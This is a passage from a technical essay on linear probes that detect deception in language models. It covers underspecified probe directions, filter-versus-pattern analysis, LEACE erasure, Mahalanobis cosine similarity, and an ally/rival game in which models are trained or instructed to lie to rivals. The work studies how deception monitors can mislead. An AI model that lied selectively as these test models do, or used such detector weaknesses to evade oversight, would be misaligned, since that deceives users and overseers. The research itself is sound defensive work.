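In a two-dimensional example, the deceptive training activations are all at (1, 0) and the honest ones are all at (−1, 0), so the second coordinate is always 0. The best probe is almost exactly (1, 0). The probe (1, 10) gives every training example the same score as (1, 0), and the penalty on its larger weights adds only about 0.01 to the loss. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.1, so they are 84 degrees apart. The two probes also give the same score to any new activation whose second coordinate is 0. But for a new activation at (−1, 0.2), the first probe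 gives a score of −1, or honest, and the second gives +1, or deceptive.

Language models have many such axes. With 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, the centred activations vary along at most 999 axes, leaving at least 3,097 with no variance. Without a penalty, the weights along those axes could take any value, so the ellipsoid would be infinitely long. The penalty makes its length finite by keeping the weights small, regardless of how the network encodes deception.

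The labels determine the centre of the ellipsoid but not its shape, which depends only on the activations and the two constants. So a researcher can find the poorly constrained axes, and check whether new activations vary along them, without labelling the new data.

The exact result holds only for squared loss. For logistic regression, the set near the best probe is only approximately an ellipsoid, and its shape depends partly on the labels. A tolerance on the loss also excludes some probes that rank examples just as well. Doubling *w* can greatly raise the squared error, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. The set of probes with nearly the best AUROC therefore extends beyond the ellipsoid.

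### Equally good predictors on new data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) studies underspecification by testing equally good predictors on changed data. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate *β* and an infectious period of *D* days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. But the model's standard formula predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second.

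Their experiment on genetic prediction is closer to probing, because the predictors are linear. People inherit many genetic variants together, in clusters whose members carry nearly the same information. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of one variant per cluster. They trained the predictors on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database.

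All 1,000 variants did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their errors varied far more on non-British participants, and performance on the British test poorly predicted performance on the non-British test (rank correlation 0.135). A standard method for choosing the variants had a slight advantage on British participants and none on non-British participants.

The ellipsoid helps explain this result. If two variants almost always occur together, the difference between them has almost no variance, so weight can move from one to the other with little increase in loss. In a population where the variants occur separately more often, the model's predictions depend more on which variant has the weight.

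D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then tested the copies on heavily corrupted versions of the images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

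| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Increased brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would be most accurate on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet the networks had similar accuracies, but a pair of networks disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

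The spread between the networks is the evidence for underspecification. When predictors that tied on the original test get very different results on a new one, the training data did not determine how they would behave there. A fall in average accuracy could instead come from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which a misleading clue helps a predictor do well on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every network trained well on such images would tend to learn the same clue and fail in the same way when it is missing.

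The two problems can occur together. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes all did much worse on Roleplaying than on held-out facts, but some did worse than others.

### One network, many readouts

In most of this research, the competing models are the systems that make the predictions. Replacing one with another changes which defendants count as high-risk or how a computer classifies a photograph. A deception probe only reads from a language model, so replacing the probe leaves the model unchanged. Roger's 20 accurate truth probes on UnifiedQA are therefore not evidence that the network has 20 mechanisms for truth, and it could have one, several or none.

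Breiman described nature as a black box whose inputs and outputs are all that statisticians can observe. When a language model's weights are available, researchers can also record all its internal values, change them and run it again. This makes the problem easier in one way, because they have more evidence than how well each probe fits.

In another way, the problem is harder for a deception probe, because it predicts labels that researchers assigned to the text, whereas Breiman's equations predict the output of the box that the statistician wants to understand. Even if one direction fitted the labels far better than all others, the network might not use it.

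A study by Fisher and colleagues is closer to the case of probes because it also concerns a fixed system. They wanted to know how much COMPAS, a proprietary tool for estimating a defendant's risk of re-offending, relies on race and sex. Since they could not inspect it, they fitted many models to its scores and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on those variables. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of the accurate models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. Their models predicted the tool's own output, whereas deception probes usually predict the researcher's labels.

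Retraining the language model itself would introduce a separate kind of multiplicity. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) trace it to developers' choices of data, architecture, settings and random seeds. They define two models as exhibiting multiplicity if they perform similarly on every chosen measure of quality but differ by more than a set amount in some other respect. This definition can also describe two probes on one network, but the choices they discuss mainly produce different trained models.

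D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. These were 100 different networks, so the differences were in the networks themselves and not just in how someone measured them.

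When we claim that Llama-3.3-70B has a deception feature, the weights are fixed and only the choice of probe can vary. The broader claim that language models in general have such a feature must also hold for networks trained on other data or from other random seeds. Finding the same kind of probe in several networks would support the broader claim, but it wouldn't show which direction any of those networks uses.

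Agreement between research groups can also be misleading. Ganesh and colleagues point out that developers often follow convention without knowing how it affects the result, which makes their models alike. Researchers who copy the same prompts, token selection and fitting method will tend to get similar probe directions too, so their agreement is weak evidence that no other direction would have worked as well.

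Developers can choose a model's concepts before training instead of searching for their directions afterwards. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and placed a concept module just before the layer that scores each possible output token. Each concept has its own direction, and the module allows a token's score to be divided exactly into the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

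Researchers can therefore calculate how much a concept's direction adds to a given output instead of inferring it from a probe's accuracy. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But some of its predictions still depend on the remainder, which has no concept labels, and the model's concept labels may be wrong. Retraining from another seed could also produce a network that uses the same concepts differently.

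## Why can detectors that point in different directions give the same answers?

A direction is a list of weights, and each weight depends on what information the other coordinates already supply. When several parts of an activation carry the same information, one probe can read it from one part and another probe from another. Their directions can then be orthogonal even though their scores rise and fall together. Adding noise to the earlier two-dimensional example shows how this happens, and why removing one good probe often leaves another.

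### Two noisy copies of one signal

Let *y* be +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one, with both equally common. Each activation has two coordinates:

*h*₁ = *y* + *e*₁

*h*₂ = *y* + *e*₂

The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe (1, 0) uses only *h*₁. It is wrong when *e*₁ is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is 97.7% accurate. The probe (0, 1) uses only *h*₂ and is equally accurate. The cosine between the two probes is 0, but they disagree only when exactly one is wrong, which happens in about 4.4% of cases (2 × 0.02275 × 0.97725).

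The probe (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, which doubles the signal but raises the noise only from 0.5 to about 0.71, because independent errors partly cancel. Accuracy rises to 99.8%, with about a tenth as many mistakes as when using either coordinate alone.

The direction (1, 1) is also the direction of the mean difference, since the average deceptive activation is (1, 1) and the average honest one is (−1, −1). Removing it leaves only the difference between the coordinates, *h*₁ − *h*₂ = *e*₁ − *e*₂, where the signal *y* has cancelled out.

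The same thing happens with more coordinates. If 20 coordinates each equal *y* plus independent noise of 0.5, there are 20 orthogonal probes that are each 97.7% accurate. The class means still differ along only one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), and removing it disables all 20 probes, much as removing one direction disabled Roger's truth probes.

The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ may be correlated. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both coordinates also respond to the topic of the text. The probes are still orthogonal and each is still 97.7% accurate, but they now disagree on only 1.9% of cases, and adding them raises accuracy only to 98.0%. So the angle between two probes doesn't determine how often they disagree or whether combining them would help.

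The best probe points in the same direction as the mean difference when both coordinates are equally noisy, but not when one is noisier than the other. For example, if the standard deviation of *e*₂ rises to 1, the best probe gives less weight to *h*₂, and its direction becomes (4, 1).

| Probe | Accuracy, noise 0.5 and 0.5 | Accuracy, noise 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| (0, 1) | 97.7% | 84.1% |
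| (1, 1), the mean difference | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| (4, 1) | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| (−1, 4), orthogonal to (4, 1) | 92.7% | 77.2% |
| (1, −1), orthogonal to (1, 1) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose a researcher runs INLP on the data with unequal noise. The first round finds (4, 1) and removes it. The only direction left is (−1, 4), where a new probe is still 77% accurate, so INLP returns it as a second direction for deception. If the researcher had instead removed the mean difference, (1, 1), a new probe would have done no better than guessing, even though (1, 1) is a less accurate probe than (4, 1). So a long list of orthogonal probes can come from a single mean difference that carries everything a linear probe can use.

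### Filters and patterns

Fisher's discriminant explains where the weights (4, 1) come from. Write *Δμ* for the mean difference and *Σ*ᵂ for the covariance within each class. The separation *s* from the earlier AUROC formula is

*s*(*w*) = *w* · *Δμ* / √(*w*ᵀ*Σ*ᵂ*w*)

and the direction that makes it largest is *w* = (*Σ*ᵂ)⁻¹*Δμ*. To see why, stretch and rotate the activations so that the noise is the same in every direction. There is then no reason to avoid any direction, and the best probe is simply the mean difference. Translating that probe back into the original coordinates gives Fisher's formula. In the example, the variances are 0.25 and 1 and the mean difference is (2, 2). Dividing each entry by its variance gives (8, 2), which is the same direction as (4, 1).

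A probe's weights can reflect noise as much as signal. Neuroscientists faced this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue. They distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern shows how strongly that signal appears in each measurement.

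In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first sensor. The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first sensor's, although it records none of the brain signal.

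A detector can even give the larger weight to a sensor that doesn't distinguish the classes on its own. Haufe and colleagues also describe two classes whose averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first sensor's average differs between them. The noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated, and Fisher's discriminant uses the second sensor to cancel noise in the first. Its direction is (1, 2), which gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

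The pattern can be recovered from the filter. Haufe and colleagues prove that, up to scale, the pattern *a* belonging to a filter *w* is

*a* = *Σw*

where *Σ* is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. Each entry of *a* is the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's score. For the filter (1, 2), the formula gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to the first sensor.

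Applied to the probes in the worked example, the formula shows how misleading the angle between filters can be. With equal noise,

*Σ* = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25]

so the pattern of the probe (1, 0) is (1.25, 1) and the pattern of (0, 1) is (1, 1.25). The filters are 90 degrees apart, but their patterns are only about 13 degrees apart. With unequal noise, the best filter (4, 1) has the pattern (6, 6), which is the direction of the mean difference.

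This last result is general. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that multiplying Fisher's discriminant by the covariance always gives the mean difference. The two directions are the filter and the pattern of the same signal, so a large angle between them is not evidence that they represent different things. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' mean difference and Fisher's discriminant on Llama-3.1-8B are such a pair, apart from errors in estimating the covariance, even though they were almost at right angles.

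The possible size of the angle depends on how unevenly the activations vary. If the variance within a class is *κ* times as large along the widest direction as along the narrowest, the cosine between the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant can be as low as

2√*κ* / (*κ* + 1)

For *κ* = 4, as in the example with unequal noise, the lowest possible value is 0.8. For *κ* = 10,000, it is 0.02.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the two directions are in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. They computed a family of directions

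*w*(*λ*) = (*Σ*ᵂ + *λI*)⁻¹*Δμ*

which turns towards the mean difference as *λ* grows. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. The cosine between the two ends of the family was only 0.25 to 0.46, or an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. Which end is better for changing a model's output is a separate question.

The term *λI* is needed because researchers usually have fewer examples than dimensions, so the within-class covariance has no inverse. As *λ* shrinks to zero, the probe's direction approaches the part of the mean difference along which training examples in the same class don't vary. The probe then separates the training data perfectly, but new examples may vary along that direction.

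Experiments on image classifiers, where researchers can insert a concept themselves, suggest that the pattern is closer to the concept's real effect. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to some photographs of melanomas, brightened some X-rays of hands, and used artificial birds whose parts they could change. They compared activations with and without each feature to find the direction of its effect. For two classes, the pattern that best explains the activations is the difference between their mean activations.

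In every convolutional layer of the tested network, on all three datasets, the mean difference aligned more closely with the known direction than a trained classifier's weights did, although the weights separated the examples better. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the known direction is also a difference between activations with and without the feature. It shows which direction better describes how the feature changes the activations, but not which one later layers use.

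Better alignment also depends on the examples. The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the deceptive examples are also longer or more emotional, the mean difference will point partly towards length or emotion, and the pattern formula can't separate these from deception. Haufe and colleagues note that each filter has a unique pattern, but the quality of that pattern depends on the analysis that produced the filter.

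### Why removing one direction is enough

The signal disappears in the worked example because of a theorem about all linear probes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the classes have the same average activation. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never greater than the average of their losses, as with squared error and the loss used in logistic regression.

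One half of the proof uses that property to show that replacing every score in a class with the class's average score can't increase the expected loss. A linear probe's average score depends only on the average activation, so if the classes have the same average activation, every example now has the same score. The result is a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the probe's, so the probe can't have been better than the best constant guess.

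For the other half, start logistic regression from the best constant guess, which gives every example the probability *p*, the share of deceptive examples. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*μ*₀ − *μ*₁)

where *μ*₁ is the average deceptive activation and *μ*₀ the average honest one. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss. A constant guess can therefore be the best linear predictor only if the averages are equal.

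The theorem explains why INLP often needs many rounds. Removing a probe's direction *ŵ* deletes only the part of the mean difference that lies along *ŵ*. If the angle between *ŵ* and the mean difference is *θ*, the mean difference keeps a fraction sin *θ* of its length. With the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker found, it would keep 89% to 97% of its length, so a new probe would still have something to detect. The new probe's accuracy would depend on the noise in the remaining directions.

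*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* gives a related reason why INLP is inefficient when the probe is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The examples closest to the gap determine the probe's direction, and most examples in the interior of each class have no effect. Removing this direction closes the gap but may leave most examples of the two classes well separated.

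Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to build a method, also called LEACE, that makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − *Δμ* × [*w* · (*h* − *μ*)] / (*w* · *Δμ*)

where *w* is Fisher's discriminant and *μ* is the average of all activations. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much signal an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example with unequal noise, it reads the signal with (4, 1) and subtracts along (1, 1). The average squared change is 2.4, compared with about 2.6 for ordinary removal of the mean difference. INLP uses the filter for both steps, which is why it leaves signal behind.

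The guarantee covers only loss, and a probe with a worse loss than a constant guess can still classify more than half the examples correctly. The earlier example with four equal groups, in which a lie affirms a false statement or denies a true one, meets the theorem's condition. If each of the two records is coded as +1 or −1, lies and honest answers both average to (0, 0). Logistic regression would return a constant guess, but four linear probes are each 75% accurate.

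He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal class averages don't force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose all honest answers score 0, while 80% of deceptive answers score 1 and the other 20% score −4. Both classes average 0, but a random deceptive answer outscores a random honest one 80% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.8. A probe trained to the lowest loss on the data used for the removal would still have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data. Because that result is guaranteed, it can't show whether the removal works on new examples.

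The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear detectors. A nonlinear classifier still identified the gender association of words with 81.6% accuracy after the single projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

A signal can also survive within subgroups. He et al. used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from encoded X-rays, in a dataset where the tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung. They could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with deception if it shifted activations one way in fiction and the opposite way in business emails. The two shifts could cancel in the overall average, but a separate linear probe for each type of text could still detect them.

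### Comparing scores instead of weights

Ordinary cosine similarity compares two probes' weights even in directions where the activations barely vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations they took from Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Most of the weights therefore counted towards the cosine but had little effect on any score.

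Two probes could have the same weights on 100 coordinates that vary and different random weights, of about the same size, on 8,092 coordinates that don't vary. They would rank every example identically, but their ordinary cosine would be about 100/8,192, or 0.01, which is what two unrelated directions might have.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects this by including the covariance of the activations:

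MCS(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀ*Σw*₂ / (√(*w*₁ᵀ*Σw*₁) √(*w*₂ᵀ*Σw*₂))

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the fraction is the correlation between the scores on the data used to compute *Σ*. For the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1), this correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8, in the example with equal noise, and 0.98 with the correlated errors. Their ordinary cosine is 0 in both cases.

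Mahalanobis cosine similarity uses the covariance because it compares probe weights, while Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance because it compares activations. If a coordinate of the activations becomes 1,000 times larger, its probe weight must become 1,000 times smaller to give the same score. This rescaling can change ordinary cosine similarity, but it doesn't change Mahalanobis cosine similarity.

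*Σ* has to include the covariances between coordinates. In the example, *h*₁ and *h*₂ vary together mainly because both contain *y*. If *Σ* contained only the variance of each coordinate, the similarity of the two probes would fall from 0.8 to 0. Using the covariance within each class would also give 0 when the errors are independent, because it leaves out the signal that the coordinates share.

Two accurate probes must have related scores, even when their weights look unrelated, because each score is related to the label. With equally common classes, the correlation between a probe's score and the label is

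*r* = *s* / √(4 + *s*²)

where *s* is again the separation. If two probes have the same *r*, the correlation between their scores can't be lower than 2*r*² − 1. If their errors are unrelated within each class, it is *r*². The probes in the first example have *s* = 4, so *r*² is 0.8 and their scores must have a correlation of at least 0.6. For two probes with an AUROC of 0.96, and scores that follow bell curves, the minimum is only about 0.21. So very accurate probes have to score examples similarly, while moderately accurate ones have more room to differ.

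The same formula helps to explain why Mahalanobis cosine similarity can track a probe's performance on a different dataset almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98 in the original work on truthfulness. The comparison is between a candidate probe and a reference probe trained on the new dataset. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues prove that, if the reference is Fisher's discriminant and the classes are equally common, the similarity is

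MCS = (*s* / *z*) √((1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4))

where *s* is the candidate's separation on the new data and *z* is the largest separation that any linear probe achieves there. As *z* grows, this approaches *s*/√(4 + *s*²), the candidate's correlation with the label. The reference probe's scores are then almost a copy of the labels, so agreeing with the reference is nearly the same as being right.

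AUROC also depends on *s* and levels off in much the same way as *s* grows. The two measures therefore form almost a straight line when plotted against each other. Researchers can't use this relationship to predict performance before they have labels, because they need labelled examples from the new dataset to train the reference probe. The relationship is also weaker with other references. When Ying and colleagues used the mean difference instead of a logistic regression, *R*² fell to 0.79.

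### One cause or several

Similar scores show that differences between weights need not mean differences between features, but not that the copies have a common cause inside the network. Both coordinates in the example equal *y* plus noise, and several kinds of network could produce such data. One network might compute once whether an answer is deceptive and write the result to both coordinates. Another might use *h*₁ to record an instruction to deceive and *h*₂ to record an evasive tone, two properties that happen to occur together in every training example.

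The mean difference is (1, 1) in both networks, and removing it disables every linear probe in both. Two classes always have exactly one mean difference, however many features contribute to it. The erasure theorem would therefore give the same result for 20 unrelated features as for a single feature with 20 copies. This weakens Burns's view that the success of removing one direction in Roger's experiment was a sign that the model has only one truth-like feature.

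Two coordinates could have related errors whether they are copies of one internal judgment or separate features. Copies should both be wrong when the judgment is wrong, while separate features could make related errors if both respond to the length or topic of the text. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs examples in which the suspected causes vary independently, or has to change the activations and observe the effect.

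The scores may also stop agreeing on other data, because Mahalanobis cosine similarity depends on the covariance of the data used to compute it. In the earlier example of the near-optimal ellipsoid, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 10) give identical scores to training activations whose second coordinate is always 0, so their similarity is 1. If both coordinates varied equally and independently in a new dataset, the similarity would be about 0.1. In the network that records instructions and tone separately, a plain-spoken lie told on instruction could produce an activation near (1, −1), where the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores with opposite signs.

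In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on many kinds of true and false statements together. The first five orthogonal directions from INLP were accurate on every kind. They then removed the directions that worked across several kinds and trained new probes on one kind at a time. The new probes were accurate on the kind they were trained on but close to chance on the others.

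## Could a detector be tracking something other than deception?

Even if training always returned the same direction, we might not know what that direction measures. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate deceptive examples from honest ones, and all of the deceptive examples but none of the honest ones follow an instruction to lie. Labelling the examples by whether they follow such an instruction would sort them into the same two groups, so training would return the same probe with the same accuracy. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two properties would still coincide. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing.

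### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu designed a game in which two such labels agree on some trials and disagree on others. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays the game well tells an ally the truth and tells a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu recorded four labels, shown here for a secret bit of 1 and that code:

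| Label | Meaning | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, converted back to a bit | Varies | Varies |

Because the code changes, the letter alone can't be used to infer the answer. But truth and action are identical on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial.

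Some models learned the game through rewards. They gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and lost 1 or 2 points for the opposite answers. Others were instead instructed to deceive rivals. Jayabahu then trained logistic regressions to predict the secret bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe was trained only on ally trials and the other on both kinds. Jayabahu tested both probes on held-out rival trials.

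For the probe trained on ally trials, two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to one:

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(action) = 1

The proof takes two steps. First, the truth and action labels are the same on ally trials, so training on either gives the same probe and the same scores. Second, on rival trials, both AUROCs compare each trial whose bit is 1 with each trial whose bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is the share of these pairs in which the trial with bit 1 scores higher. The prescribed answer reverses the bit, so the AUROC for action is the share in which the trial with bit 0 scores higher. A tie counts as half towards each, so the two AUROCs add up to 1.

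This result follows from the labels alone and would hold for any activations. It doesn't determine which of the two AUROCs is high, so that has to come from experiment. These are the AUROCs for truth on rival trials, at each model's final layer:

| Model (figures from Jayabahu) | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
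| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first five rows, the probe trained on ally trials ranks rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. The last two models never learned to lie selectively. They gave every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so their answers were false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes still ranked the trials mostly by truth.

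A small example shows how one method can give either result. Suppose one coordinate of the activation records the secret bit as 1 or −1, and another records the prescribed answer as 3 or −3. Ally trials then lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best direction for these data, (1, 3), which classifies every ally trial correctly. A rival trial with a bit of 1 lies at (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, while one with a bit of 0 scores 8, so the AUROC for truth on rival trials is 0. If the sizes of the coordinates were swapped, it would be 1. Adding rival trials with truth labels to the training data changes the best direction to (1, 0), which classifies both ally and rival trials correctly.

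Jayabahu's results at different layers are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. In the models whose probes ended up ranking rival trials backwards, probes trained on ally trials at some earlier layers ranked rival trials perfectly by truth. The ranking reversed only at later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer.

### What a score below chance shows

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 would score 0.994 with its sign reversed, so its output must depend on something closely related to the secret bit. If the activations held no information about the bit, the probe should score about 0.5. The second probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations, which confirms that the information is still there. An AUROC near 0 therefore does not imply that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

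Reversing the sign wouldn't turn the first probe into a truth detector, because the reversed probe would get ally trials backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give a similar example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast them accurately by reversing his advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs.

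The low score doesn't establish that the first probe tracks the prescribed answer, either. When a model makes no mistakes in the game, its actual answer is always the prescribed one, so the probe could be tracking the actual answer instead. Comparing the probe's output with both answers on trials where the model made a mistake could show which one the probe tracks, but Jayabahu reports no such comparison.

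Below-chance scores in other research may have different causes. Jayabahu doesn't claim, for example, that aliasing explains the rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe's low score on part of MASK. The game shows only that a low score doesn't by itself establish that the model no longer represents the truth.

One comparison in the game at first suggested that training makes a model hide the truth. In a simpler version without the letter code, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of other models that played the game perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both the instructed and the rewarded models.

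### Training a new probe for every condition

Researchers often want to compare a model's activations under different prompts or at different stages of training. If they train a new probe for each condition, a change in the score can come from the activations or from the probe.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, again in the version without the letter code. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one wording, the reference, and froze it. For each of the other 14 wordings, Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials and compared it with the frozen one. On rival trials, the new probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

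The gap between the two probes was largest with a wording that told the model to lie to rivals every time. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. This is a clear case of underspecification, because a researcher with only ally trials would have no reason to prefer either probe and could reach opposite conclusions about the model depending on which one they used.

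The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread. Under two of the wordings it lied to rivals almost equally often, 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, yet the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The activations differed between wordings, but not in a way that reversed the frozen probe's ranking.

A frozen probe can also mislead when the task changes. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both allies and rivals in the original game to a version where the model must work out the bit. The frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although newly trained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both frozen and newly trained probes before attributing a difference to the model.

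### A stated bit and an inferred bit

The most important limit on Jayabahu's main result is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of part of the prompt rather than a judgment about what is true.

The version with an inferred bit partly addresses this. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more than", so the bit depends on both the numbers and the rule. In a Gemma-2-9B model with an instruction to deceive rivals, a probe trained on allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16, even though other probes at layers 8 and 16 could perfectly detect which number was larger and which rule applied. The probe reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The inferred bit's late appearance is evidence that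 the probe wasn't simply finding a copy of the prompt.

This version produced another case of aliasing. If every prompt uses "more than", the bit is 1 exactly when the first number is larger. At layers 16 and 20, probes trained on such prompts were perfect on new trials with the same rule. When Jayabahu reversed the rule, the probes' AUROC was 0.000.

But the main result didn't replicate with the inferred bit. The Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the correct answer 73.3% of the time. Its ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374. Three attempts to teach models this version through rewards failed.

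The probe trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, about twice as many as the other probe, and Jayabahu didn't test probes with equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The better probe also needs examples of deception with known answers, which researchers may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not that the model uses it to answer.

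### Negation, random words and other people's opinions

Researchers had found probes tracking the wrong property well before Jayabahu's game. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) truth probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained small neural networks on true and false statements about several subjects, then tested them on a subject left out of training. At the three layers they tried, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

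On the negated facts, these probes scored between about 18%, the score expected if they ignored the word "not", and about 82%, the score expected if they handled negation properly. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Jayabahu reports that Bürger and colleagues later found that a direction trained on affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether a sentence contains a negation. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separated the two.

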